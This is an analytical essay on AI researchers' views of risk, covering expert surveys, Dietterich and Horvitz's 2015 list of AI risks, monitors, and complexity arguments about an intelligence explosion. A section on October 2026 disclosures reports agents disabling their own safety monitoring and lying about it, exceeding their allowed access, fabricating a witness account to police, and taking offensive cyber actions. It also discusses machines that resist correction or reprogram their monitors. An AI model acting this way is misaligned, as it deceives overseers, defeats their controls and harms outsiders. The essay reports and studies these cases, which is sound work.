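In 2016 Katja Grace, who had found the error in Armstrong and Sotala's study of 95 forecasts, began a much larger survey with several colleagues. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) lists Dafoe among them. The team wrote to everyone who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 of 1,634 people replied. This avoided the main fault of Müller and Bostrom's sample, which included some people because they had attended a conference about AGI.

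They also described Russell's argument about badly specified goals and asked whether it pointed to an important problem. Alexander reported on Slate Star Codex that 70 per cent called the problem at least moderately important, but 63 per cent thought that work on it was less valuable at that time than work on other problems in AI. This evidence, which Etzioni's poll lacked, partly supports him, because most researchers did not think the problem was urgent even though most accepted that there was something to worry about.

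Grace and her colleagues repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares all three rounds. The surveys' standard for human-level AI was higher than Müller and Bostrom's, since machines had to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
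| Year with a 50% chance of machines that do every task better | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year with a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation better | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Share wanting society to give AI safety research higher priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

The expected date barely moved in the six years before ChatGPT, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year. The median chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5 per cent throughout. If worry depended only on how soon people expect AI, as Etzioni's headline implied, the two figures should have moved together.

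The dates themselves are not very reliable. A machine that can do every task better than people can presumably do every job better too, yet respondents expected machines to reach the job milestone about 70 years after the task milestone. The answers also depended on how the question was asked. The researchers asked some people how likely human-level AI was within a given number of years, and others how many years it would take to reach a given likelihood. In 2023, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years, and the second group's within 17. Etzioni's poll also supplied the years, which may have led the fellows he surveyed to give later answers.

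The 2016 respondents' forecasts for specific tasks were sometimes far too cautious. They thought machines were nearly 50 years from doing original high-level research in mathematics, but by the autumn of 2026, AI systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had worked on for decades.

Opinions about danger also depend on a question's wording, though less strongly. In 2023, 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the question, put the chance of human extinction or something comparably bad at 10 per cent or more. More than half also said other people's fears about AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research. Many researchers evidently think the public worries for the wrong reasons, but still see some chance of catastrophe themselves. Seniority made little difference to how respondents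 rated the worst outcomes, so Etzioni's choice to poll senior people may not have mattered much.

Other surveys that Grace and colleagues review had similar results, though the figures differ. In 2022, 36 per cent of researchers in computational linguistics agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as nuclear war. Knowing the field well evidently does not make people less worried than outsiders. In a forecasting tournament that year, AI experts gave a median probability of 3 per cent for extinction by 2100, while people with strong records in general forecasting gave 0.38 per cent.

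AAAI surveyed researchers again for the report of a new AAAI presidential panel, published in March 2025. Of 475 respondents, 76 per cent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Like Etzioni's question nine years earlier, this one was about what researchers can build, and the answers don't show how dangerous they thought it would be. Meanwhile, forecasters outside the field came to expect AGI sooner, with the median date on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, moving from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025.

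### Who signed in 2023

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, asked well-known people to endorse its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement reads, in part, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and puts that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Of the four researchers who answered the 2014 warnings, Horvitz signed, as Microsoft's chief scientific officer. Brooks, Etzioni and Dietterich were not among the several hundred signatories the center displayed in October 2024.

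Hinton and Norvig signed too. Etzioni had named both in 2016 when he argued that experts did not see a threat. They may have changed their minds as the technology improved, or they may have thought all along that superintelligence was dangerous even if it was distant. Etzioni's poll can't show which, because he didn't ask about danger. Russell, McAllester and Selman also signed, so both chairs of the 2009 panel, Horvitz and Selman, and the head of its group on loss of control endorsed the statement, although the panel had advised scientists to reassure the public.

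The statement is another list of names and no better than Alexander's as a measure of opinion in the field. The Center for AI Safety confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, but a signature gives neither a date nor a probability. Horvitz had told the BBC in 2015 that he did not expect people to lose control of AI, but he had also told NPR that even a small chance of it was worth working to prevent, so he could sign the statement without changing his view.

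## What did Dietterich and Horvitz ask computer scientists to work on?

Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz mainly wanted their colleagues to work on the faults of AI systems already in use or soon to be. *Rise of Concerns About AI* (2015) sorts these faults into five classes: bugs, cyberattacks, instructions that a machine takes too literally, bad handovers between people and machines, and damage to jobs and incomes. Dietterich and Horvitz also wanted researchers to keep studying how people might lose control of machine intelligence, even if the risks seemed "very small and far in the future", but they introduced the near-term list with the words "More importantly".

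The essay, published in October 2015, revised a blog post from January. Its most debatable claim is that many stories about superintelligence escaping control are really about a badly worded order. Readers can now compare that claim with real cases, because in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of misbehaviour by their own agents.

### The five risks

Like other software, AI has bugs, and Dietterich and Horvitz wanted it tested as carefully as the programs that fly aircraft and spacecraft. Engineers test those programs with great care because programming errors had already caused deaths and very expensive failures. Machine learning makes testing harder. An engineer can read and check a hand-written rule such as "sound the alarm below 500 feet", but a learning program works out its own rules from examples, and nobody may be able to say what they are. The program may also have to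 handle a case that was not in the examples. In a video about the essay for Communications of the ACM, Dietterich mentioned a program that gives medical recommendations and is used on a patient with a new disease. If the program has only learned to choose among 50 known diseases, it will choose one of those.

Dietterich and Horvitz suggested adding a second process that would monitor a system's behaviour, check it against the designer's core intentions, and step in or raise the alarm if the two diverge. Suppose a hospital robot carries medicines, and its monitor enforces a single rule that it must not exceed walking pace within two metres of a person. The robot's camera software mistakes a patient in a wheelchair for a parked trolley, and the robot speeds up. The monitor's separate heat sensor detects a warm body a metre and a half away, so the monitor cuts the motors. It can do this without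 identifying what went wrong with the camera software, so it can stop errors that no tester has found. But it can enforce only intentions that somebody has turned into a rule, a limit it shares with Weld and Etzioni's 1994 list of constraints.

Cyberattacks threaten all software, but attackers can also tamper with the data an AI system learns from or with the numbers that encode its preferences. For instance, a self-driving car has to weigh a minute's delay against a small risk of collision. An attacker who multiplied the weight on delay by 100 would make the car dangerous without changing its code. Dietterich and Horvitz wrote that nobody should put AI in charge of high-stakes decisions before being confident that it can survive a large-scale attack. They also expected AI to help defend against attacks by learning to recognise malware and detecting abnormal behaviour inside a system.

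Dietterich and Horvitz named the risk of over-literal obedience after the Sorcerer's Apprentice. In Goethe's poem, an apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water, then can't remember the word that stops it, and the house floods. In their modern version, a passenger tells a self-driving car to get to the airport "as quickly as possible". The car might drive at 125 miles per hour and endanger everyone on the road. They wanted AI systems to work out what people intend, and to consider whether most people would find a request normal or reasonable. The systems should also stop and ask when necessary, and "always be open for feedback".

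Under *shared autonomy*, Dietterich and Horvitz discussed the handover of control from machines to people. Investigators had linked airline accidents to misunderstandings that arose when pilots took over from the autopilot. People who haven't been paying close attention don't know what is going on, so they make poor decisions. Dietterich and Horvitz favoured collaboration between people and machines in general. They praised Foldit, an online game whose players had worked with computers to solve the structure of a viral protein in three weeks, and a program that sorts images of galaxies and calls on human astronomers when it needs them. The galaxy program can wait for an astronomer to respond, but a car at 70 miles per hour covers about 250 metres in the eight seconds that a driver might need to look up and understand the road. They wanted the machine to predict when it would need a person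 and supply the necessary information in advance. For example, a car that knows of roadworks two miles ahead could alert the driver at once.

The last of their five risks was economic. They wrote that automation was probably at least partly responsible for the growing gap between output per person and the median wage. In the video, Dietterich also asked whether a very small group would own the AI systems and take all the profits. They proposed no technical remedy for this risk, but called for policies to share the gains broadly and for research with economists and political scientists. They thought current research was already addressing the other four risks, but that more was needed.

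### When a machine should ask

Dietterich and Horvitz didn't explain how a machine would decide when to ask. One answer from Horvitz's own field is, roughly, to compare the expected value of acting, asking and doing nothing. They cite his 1999 paper on software that shares the initiative with its user.

Take an assistant that has to tidy a disk and finds an old folder. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the folder gone. Deleting it is worth 10 if the user does and −100 if the user doesn't. Asking costs 1, for the interruption, after which the assistant does the right thing. Leaving the folder alone is worth 0. The expected values are then:

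- delete: 10*p* − 100(1 − *p*) = 110*p* − 100
- ask first: 10*p* − 1
- leave it: 0

| Chance that the user wants the folder gone | Delete | Ask first | Leave it | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −94.5 | −0.5 | 0 | Leave it |
| 50% | −45 | 4 | 0 | Ask first |
| 90% | −1 | 8 | 0 | Ask first |
| 99.5% | 9.45 | 8.95 | 0 | Delete |

Asking is best when *p* is between 10 and 99 per cent. If the folder were ten times as valuable, the upper limit would rise to 99.9 per cent. So the assistant becomes more careful as the stakes rise, even though no one wrote a rule about folders.

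The method can fail in two ways. If the assistant is 99.5 per cent sure and wrong, it deletes the folder without asking. It also asks only because its score depends on what the user wants. If its designers had scored it on gigabytes freed, the user's answer could never raise the score and asking would still lower it by 1, so the assistant would never ask, however well it could predict the answer.

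### From January to October

The earlier version, Dietterich and Horvitz's *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2015), appeared on 26 January on the blog of the Computing Community Consortium, a group that promotes computing research. AAAI was holding its winter meeting in Texas that week. Much but not all of the wording remained in the October version.

| | January 2015 | October 2015 |
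|---|---|---|
| Risks listed | Programming errors, cyberattacks, the Sorcerer's Apprentice | The same three, plus shared autonomy and socioeconomic effects |
| The car on its way to the airport | Does 300 mph and runs over pedestrians | Does 125 mph and puts pedestrians at risk |
| Fears of out-of-control superintelligence | Cases of people failing to instruct the machine correctly | "Many" are variations on the Sorcerer's Apprentice |
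| Doomsday scenarios | "more in the realm of science fiction than science fact" | No such sentence |
| Before AI controls dangerous systems or high-stakes decisions | A high degree of assurance that it will behave safely | Confidence that it can survive large-scale cyberattacks |

The January text already included the example of pilots and their autopilots, but it did not yet list handovers as a separate risk. In the October essay, Dietterich and Horvitz took the long-term worry more seriously. They said researchers should continue to investigate loss of control, and called for "deeper study" of whether superintelligence or anything else could lead to "even temporary losses of control". They also asked for safety practices if the danger proved significant. Their first reference was Bostrom's book.

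Dietterich and Horvitz didn't explain why they dropped the line about science fiction. They probably hadn't changed their minds, since in the October video Dietterich still called the Frankenstein story, in which people create something they can't control, a great plot that was "really far away from our daily experience" of AI. They may have thought the sentence too dismissive for a journal read by the whole field. The later text was also less strict in one respect. In January they had written that AI must not control potentially dangerous systems without strong assurance that it would behave safely. In October they attached a firm condition only to cyberattacks and otherwise wrote that computer scientists "must work to ensure" safe behaviour.

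Newspaper readers mostly saw a simpler message. In January, the BBC ran a headline about Horvitz that included "Out of control AI will not kill us". He had talked about losing control of AI, not about it killing people, in a video marking a prize from AAAI. He did say he fundamentally didn't expect to see that loss of control, so the headline wasn't absurd. His reason was that "we will be very proactive in terms of how we field AI systems", which is a forecast about how people will behave and could turn out wrong without any change in the technology. In the same video, he predicted that AI would be the next, and perhaps the last, great battlefield among the big technology companies. That prediction has held up very well, and it makes the other one less comforting, since companies in a race have less time to be careful.

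The BBC reported that Horvitz did worry about privacy, which is not among the five risks he and Dietterich listed. He feared that AI systems would piece together more and more about people from scattered data, and suggested that a service might promise its users that the chance of anyone looking at a given query was only one in 10,000.

Dietterich's public remarks between the two versions of the essay were narrower than either. In March he said, "The biggest risk is that those algorithms may not always work," in a news release from his university, *Artificial intelligence systems more apt to fail than to destroy* (Stauth, 2015). He welcomed the new attention to AI risk, which he considered long overdue, and the $10 million that Musk had just given for safety research. But he thought the realistic dangers were mistakes, breakdowns and attacks by malicious people. He wanted engineers to build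 systems that stay safe even when their AI components make errors.

This leaves out the car on the way to the airport, which endangers people because its algorithms work perfectly. A back-up that takes over when a component fails doesn't help if the component is doing what its goal requires. Dietterich had described this problem himself two months earlier, but anyone who read only the news release would have thought the danger came from AI working badly.

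Microsoft's own announcement of the October essay, Linn's *Artificial intelligence is raising concerns*, was more balanced. Linn quoted the sentence about loss of control near the top and said that researchers should concentrate on near-term problems while also addressing fears about the future.

### Superintelligence as a misread instruction

Dietterich and Horvitz wrote only a few sentences about superintelligence. They doubted that an intelligence explosion was possible, because computational complexity limits learning and reasoning. In the passage about the car, they wrote that many of the scenarios of superintelligence out of control "are variations on this theme", and that in all of these examples people had failed to instruct the machine correctly.

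There is a good case for research on how machines can infer what people mean, since it would help with both a car in 2015 and a superintelligence in 2100. In Bostrom's paperclip example and Russell's argument about badly specified objectives, the harm comes from what the instruction left out, and a machine that aimed at what its owner meant would not cause it. Many computer scientists found Bostrom's problem too remote to study, but they could start on this part of it straight away, with programs they already had.

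The objection is that greater ability creates a different kind of problem. When a car speeds, the passenger can shout, the police can stop it, and the manufacturer can correct the software before the next trip. These remedies work only if the machine doesn't resist correction. But a machine with the wrong goal has a reason to resist, since Bostrom's instrumental goals include keeping one's present goals. A car has no means of resisting, but a machine much cleverer than its makers might, and they could then be unable to correct even the first badly worded instruction.

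Dietterich and Horvitz's remedies don't fully solve this problem. "Always be open for feedback" is the property that would solve it, and they deserve credit for naming it. But they stated it as a requirement and didn't say how to build it into a machine that has a reason to resist feedback. Their monitor has a similar weakness. The hospital robot can't reprogram the device that cuts its motors, but a program that is good at programming might well be able to reprogram its monitor.

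A defender could reply that "let us correct you" is one more instruction, so a machine that resists correction is one that people have failed to instruct. But then any harm a machine does in pursuit of a goal would count as a failure of instruction, which leaves the claim with very little content. The reply also fits modern systems badly. Developers train a language model on examples and rewards instead of writing a goal into it line by line, and what it learns may differ from what they wanted, even if the instruction it later receives is clear.

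The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made this objection about the models of 2026, after OpenAI disclosed some of their misbehaviour. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, he praised the company for pausing its internal use of a model to build new safeguards. But he thought the models had a deeper fault, because they would get round their restrictions to finish a task even when this was "obviously not what the user wants". He compared them to a genie that knows what its master means and doesn't care, a description that also fits the assistant scored on gigabytes.

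In 2015 the two halves of the problem were hard to separate because no machine understood people well enough to be such a genie. The technology of the time was far from producing an assistant that could judge what most people would call reasonable, and Dietterich and Horvitz were right to call for work on one. Language models have since supplied much of that understanding. Any current chatbot can explain why a passenger in a hurry does not want to travel at 125 miles per hour. If the problem had been only that machines misread people, it should be fading by now.

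Dietterich and Horvitz also described a danger that doesn't depend on superintelligence. They imagined an autonomous system with access to weapons, a large share of the financial markets, machines that synthesise biological molecules, or online markets where it could assign tasks. Without careful supervision, such a system "would not need to be particularly intelligent to pose risks". This passage has aged better than the one about superintelligence, because it describes AI agents' situation in 2026 fairly well.

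### The disclosures of October 2026

On 20 October 2026 OpenAI reported that two of its agents had weakened the systems that watch for misbehaviour. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) gives the details. On 3 October an agent carrying out a repair switched off automatic alerts to the security team. It treated an earlier instruction not to send messages while it searched the company's chat as a reason to do so. Three days later OpenAI discovered that another agent, while moving a program, had removed the program's monitor to make the result match a reference copy. That agent then told its user that it had not removed the monitor.

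The first case is almost a textbook example of the Sorcerer's Apprentice problem, because the machine took a sensible order given for one purpose and applied it literally to another. The second began the same way, with an agent that took "make it match" too far. The false denial is harder to classify, since no instruction called for it. It is closest to the shared autonomy risk, because people can't sensibly take over from a machine that misreports what it has done. But Dietterich and Horvitz had worried about people who weren't paying attention, and this denial would have misinformed even an attentive programmer.

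Both agents had also considered whether to keep the safeguards before they weakened them. OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation yet. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), the company had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring. If they were too eager, Dietterich and Horvitz's account of the problem holds up well, but if they tend to evade monitoring, the critics were right that the problem changes.

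Anthropic's disclosures that month are also mixed. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), from 9 October, sorts the cases into four groups. Anthropic's model Claude had exploited a flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data it was not supposed to have, and got round the limits on its own web tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes one case in which a model told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide and recalled seeing someone who matched the description. The Sorcerer's Apprentice label fits this kind of case quite well, because a person who asks a program to try out a website does not normally want it to make up a witness account.

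The essay's section on cyberattacks fits less well with a test in which Britain's AI Security Institute gave the model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left the internet connected, and the safeguards of the public models were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. Dietterich and Horvitz discussed AI as the target of an attack and as a tool for defence, and Dietterich had warned in March 2015 of malicious people using AI to attack. The section doesn't cover a case like this one, where the model did the harm and nobody involved had any malicious intent.

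The model may have thought that the real organisations were part of the game. Anthropic tested this explanation for a set of earlier incidents that it described in September. Its researchers edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, then ran the model again. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions. This is probably the best evidence against treating such cases as mere misunderstandings.

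The same assessment contains evidence on the other side. The models kept trying to solve the exercises they had been given, did not try to hide what they did, and sometimes tried to end the task. Anthropic thought such behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody is telling the model to carry out a cyberattack. The models seem to have persisted with an assigned task despite suspecting that it was causing harm, which is quite different from resisting correction for the sake of their own plans.

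Some of the failures were human error. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August, says the company reviewed its recent internal tests and found several mistakes in how it had set up the isolated environments. Its models had exploited these mistakes, but without compromising any outside system. Such errors belong with the bugs, even though they were in the software around the AI and not in the AI itself. The company's response was very close to what Dietterich and Horvitz had proposed in 2015. It built a classifier that watches for a model trying to break out of its test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

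A monitor can help only if it is running and somebody acts on what it finds. OpenAI's mid-October disclosures suggest that this is a practical difficulty as well as a philosophical one. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company rated two newly disclosed incidents as "critical" but took months to discover them. The agents that disabled their monitoring in October make the difficulty worse. In 2015, Dietterich and Horvitz treated the monitor as the remedy for other faults and did not discuss what would happen if the system tampered with it.

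Four of the five headings cover something that happened in 2026, and the fifth, on jobs and incomes, concerns effects that no single incident could reveal. The list was a good guide to where to look for trouble but a weaker explanation of it, because several of the agents seem to have understood that they were doing something people might not want. The companies chose which cases to publish and mostly didn't say how many tasks went well, so nobody outside can tell how common this behavior is. None of these agents was a superintelligence, so we can't tell from the incidents what a much more capable system would do, but they do show that a system can weaken human oversight during a routine job without being smarter than its makers.

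Horvitz has become more concerned about how well people understand AI. In June, *Researchers warn advanced AI agents are quietly creating a knowledge gap* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that he thought people were struggling to keep up with its progress and had a "narrowing window to understand AI". He didn't say that they would lose control of it, but he sounded much less confident than in 2015, when he was sure they would be proactive. A monitor that checks a system against its designer's intentions is of little use if the designer can no longer tell what the system is doing. In the October 2015 video, Dietterich called the short-term fears "definitely justified" but saw no reason to expect intelligence to take off once it passed some threshold. He thought the big challenge was to make AI robust to "unknown unknowns".

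## Does the difficulty of computation rule out an intelligence explosion?

The difficulty of computation makes an intelligence explosion harder but doesn't rule it out. A machine can't get much better at the hardest problems just by running faster, so it would have to keep discovering shortcuts. Dietterich and Horvitz made this argument in only one sentence of *Rise of Concerns About AI* and added that machines redesigning themselves might still bring "significant jumps in competencies". Dietterich had explained his doubts about an explosion in an essay earlier in 2015, and Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, had published a blunter version of the argument that January.

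### Why a faster machine gains so little

Some problems have solutions that are easy to check but seem very hard to find. In *Fifty Years of P vs. NP and the Possibility of the Impossible*, Lance Fortnow, the complexity theorist who had discussed the Singularity with McAllester in 2009, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. If somebody names 300 people, a computer can quickly check all 44,850 pairs. But nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying every possible group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try.

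Computer scientists put a problem in the class *NP* if a computer can check a proposed answer quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. A problem is *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as everything in NP, so a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. An *NP-complete* problem, such as the Facebook problem, is both NP-hard and in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no fast methods exist for these problems, but nobody has proved it.

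Suppose a program has to choose which of *n* parcels to load so that a lorry carries exactly its maximum weight. Each parcel is a yes-or-no choice, so trying every combination takes 2^n steps, and each extra parcel doubles the work.

| Steps the computer has time for | Method | Parcels it can handle |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | Try everything: 2^n steps | About 50 |
| 10^18 | Try everything: 2^n steps | About 60 |
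| 10^15 | Use a shortcut: 2^(n/2) steps | About 100 |

A machine 1,000 times faster can handle only ten more parcels, because each extra parcel doubles the work and ten doublings multiply it by about 1,000. A better algorithm helps much more: split the parcels into two halves, list every total weight that can be made from each half, and look for a pair, one from each list, that adds up to the right total. Each list has only 2^(n/2) entries, so the original computer can handle about 100 parcels if it has enough memory.

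In Bostrom's formula, the speed of improvement is effort divided by difficulty. Suppose a machine's effort equals its intelligence *I*, but the difficulty of improving it is 2^I. Its rate of improvement is then *I*/2^I, which falls from 1/2 when *I* is 1 to about 1/100 when *I* is 10. The machine would keep improving, but more and more slowly. The argument is weak because it assumes that improving intelligence is this hard, which nobody has shown.

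### Littman's version

Littman wrote *'Rise of the Machines' is Not a Likely Future* in response to the open letter of January 2015 and the alarming headlines that followed it. He praised Bostrom's account of current technology but argued that the intelligence explosion "demonstrably violates what we know of computer science and natural intelligence".

Littman traced the idea of an explosion to Moore's law, which he described as computers getting exponentially faster since the 1950s. He pointed out that the cost of producing chips had also been rising exponentially, and that quantum physics limits how quickly a transistor can work. This is a good objection to simply extending the trend. It doesn't answer Good's argument that machines would take over the work of designing machines, and it fails against Bostrom for the same reason. But Littman was right that ingenuity is not the only bottleneck,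 because somebody still has to manufacture any better chip that a program designs.

Littman also wrote that most of the problems people associate with human intelligence are NP-complete. His example was factoring large numbers to break codes, but nobody has shown that factoring is NP-complete, and most experts doubt it. When people solve NP-complete problems, he wrote, "by and large, we cheat." They build a cartoonish model of the part of the world that interests them and reason about that, giving up accuracy to make the problem manageable. He added that no computer could accurately simulate reality faster than reality itself.

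That may well be true, but a program can still forecast the weather in time because it leaves out nearly every detail. If people can be intelligent by taking shortcuts, machines can take shortcuts too, and perhaps do it better. Littman's account of how people think therefore undermines his case against machines that think better than people. *Michael Littman Refutes "Doomsday" AI Fears In Live Science* (Polhemus, 2015) announced the essay on Brown's website, but "refutes" is too strong.

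### Hard in theory, often solvable in practice

If a problem is NP-hard, there is probably no fast method that finds the exact answer in *every* case, but many actual cases are far easier than the worst ones. Fortnow describes how the mathematician Bill Cook and colleagues tackled an NP-complete problem, finding the shortest walk past 49,687 British pubs. The number of possible routes has more than 211,000 digits, yet they found the shortest one and proved it was. For a map of over two million stars, they settled for a route at most 0.0024 per cent longer than the best one.

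*Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, lists further ways around the problem, such as changing the task. A warehouse robot may see worse than a person, but its owners can paint lines and barcodes on the floor so that it can always locate itself. Gwern also points out that machines beat everyone at Go, even though the game is at least as hard as the problems in NP when the board can be any size.

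People face the same mathematical limits as machines, so those limits don't rule out machines overtaking them. Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist whom Gwern quotes, wrote that robots could defeat humanity without solving every NP problem. They would need only "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics" that evolution gave people. Quite small advantages can be enough. Chess is equally complex for both players, but by the standard rating formula, the program Komodo, rated about 3358 in 2016, would be expected to score 94 per cent of the points against Magnus Carlsen at his peak rating of 2882. Leaving draws aside, it would win about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches.

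The writer Ramez Naam had used complexity to argue that self-improvement would stall. If designing a mind of intelligence *N* takes *N*² units of effort, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a mind only √2 times as intelligent as the team, or about 70 per cent of the AI's own level. Gwern replies that the AI could do better by copying itself. Naam also assumed a fixed amount of computing power, but a successful AI or its owners could get more.

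Computational hardness still matters in some areas, such as cryptography. According to Fortnow, the advances that solved so many practical problems have had little effect there, so even a superintelligence might be unable to break good encryption by calculation. It might not need to, since spies usually steal the keys or bug the computer instead. Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, still defends the argument from hardness, calling complexity a sturdier basis than intuitions about intelligence for judging what AI can do. He is right that "intelligence" has no agreed technical definition, but complexity theory, though precise, doesn't help much here because it addresses the wrong question.

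The remaining question is whether AI would speed up research faster than the research gets harder. Suppose it takes 12 months to design a new generation of AI, and each generation does research twice as fast as the one before. If each new design needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, the next one takes 12 × 1.5 ÷ 2 = 9 months, the one after that takes less than 7, and an infinite series of generations would take four years in total. In practice a shortage of chips or electricity would end the series sooner, as Littman's point about production suggests. But if each design needs three times as much research as the last, the waits lengthen to 18 months, then 27, and there is no explosion. Complexity theory doesn't determine which case is real. Economists have begun to model the question. The *Notes* web page of METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, describes a July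 2026 paper on whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself.

### Dietterich's four steps

Dietterich used the complexity argument more carefully than Littman did. In *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, his answer to the same Edge question that Brooks had answered, Dietterich (2015) objected to the comparison with a nuclear chain reaction, in which people wrote as if researchers were piling up "Smartonium" that would go off once there was enough of it in one place. He argued that an explosion would not happen by accident, because somebody would have to build a system that could repeat four steps.

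1. *Experiment on the world.* Otherwise the system can't get beyond what people already know. Dietterich allowed that pure reasoning can be enough in mathematics and some parts of physics, but elsewhere scientists need evidence, which is why they built the Large Hadron Collider. He thought this step was clearly feasible, since a few "automated scientists" already existed. One of them may have been Adam, a robot that formed its own hypotheses about yeast and tested them, as MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* describes.
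2. *Discover simplifying structure.* The experiments must reveal shortcuts that avoid exponential work, as splitting the parcels into two halves does. One shortcut isn't enough. The system has to keep finding them.
3. *Design new computing methods.* The system turns its discoveries into better algorithms and hardware. Researchers had already automated some algorithm design, so Dietterich considered this feasible too.
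4. *Grant autonomy and resources to the results.* The new systems must be able to run experiments and build still more powerful "offspring". He knew of no system that had done this.

Only the fourth step, "reproduction with autonomy", seemed dangerous to him. The first three produce knowledge and designs, which people can study before using them. In the fourth, nearly all the offspring would fail, as most new software does at first, but after enough attempts "we cannot rule out the possibility of an intelligence explosion".

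Dietterich then considered how to prevent an intelligence explosion. The second step would fail if all the important shortcuts were already known, but he noted that few computer scientists would say their research had reached its limits, so he didn't rely on complexity for protection. The third step could be regulated, but the rules would be difficult to enforce. He therefore wanted people to control the fourth step by limiting the resources that an automated designer can give to its creations. Some writers had warned that a devious system could talk people into giving it more resources. Dietterich thought this made great science fiction, but that "in practice it is easy to limit the resources" of a new system, since engineers do so every day when they test things.

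Engineers mostly test systems that don't try to get around their limits, so their daily experience is a poor guide to a machine that might. Dietterich also assumed that people would want to keep the limits, but a company whose AI has just designed a better AI has an obvious commercial reason to give the new one more computers.

### Where the steps stand in late 2026

| Step | Dietterich's view in 2015 | Position in late 2026 |
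|---|---|---|
| Experiment on the world | Feasible | Met for experiments on computers, including AI research; partly met for physical science |
| Discover simplifying structure | Needed again and again | Met in mathematics; partly met in AI research |
| Design new computing methods | Feasible, but few systems attempted it | Largely met, under human supervision |
| Grant autonomy and resources | No known case | Met only in small part |

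The clearest progress on the second step is in mathematics. AI systems have proved major theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and an OpenAI model has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The anonymous LessWrong writer gw (2026) guesses in *gw's Shortform* that this model came from the same basic training as GPT-6.2, OpenAI's latest public model. Dietterich had listed theorem-proving among the NP-hard problems, so these proofs are good evidence that hardness in theory need not stop a machine in practice. But he had also named mathematics as a field where pure reasoning can suffice, so the proofs provide little evidence about sciences that depend on experiments.

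AI research does depend on experiments, but a program can run most of them on a computer. In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which estimates that its model Claude led about 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means roughly that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude at least collaborated on over 90 per cent of the work, but did none of it entirely on its own.

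The Chinese technology site IT之家 explains the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic extracted about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and internal messages and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI had done the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude rated how far AI had taken over.

Knowing which task is worth doing is harder than doing it. Anthropic also tested how well Claude could choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

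This help seems to be speeding Anthropic up. AP (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast in the autumn of 2026 as a year earlier. Outsiders can't retrace the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

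OpenAI's figures on *pretraining*, the first stage of building a language model, look even more dramatic. In this stage the model learns to predict text, and its *loss* measures how badly it predicts unseen text. In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) drew two straight lines through these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

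A bend like this might be the start of an intelligence explosion, but it might also have a much more ordinary cause. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss despite coming nearly three years apart. The first line was therefore unusually flat. Gw thinks that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and benefited from two years of human research all at once. This probably accounts for much of the bend.

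The flat stretch also understated overall progress. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports scores of 127 and 149 for them on a measure of general capability. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that pretraining loss doesn't measure. AI progress as a whole has therefore probably not sped up sevenfold.

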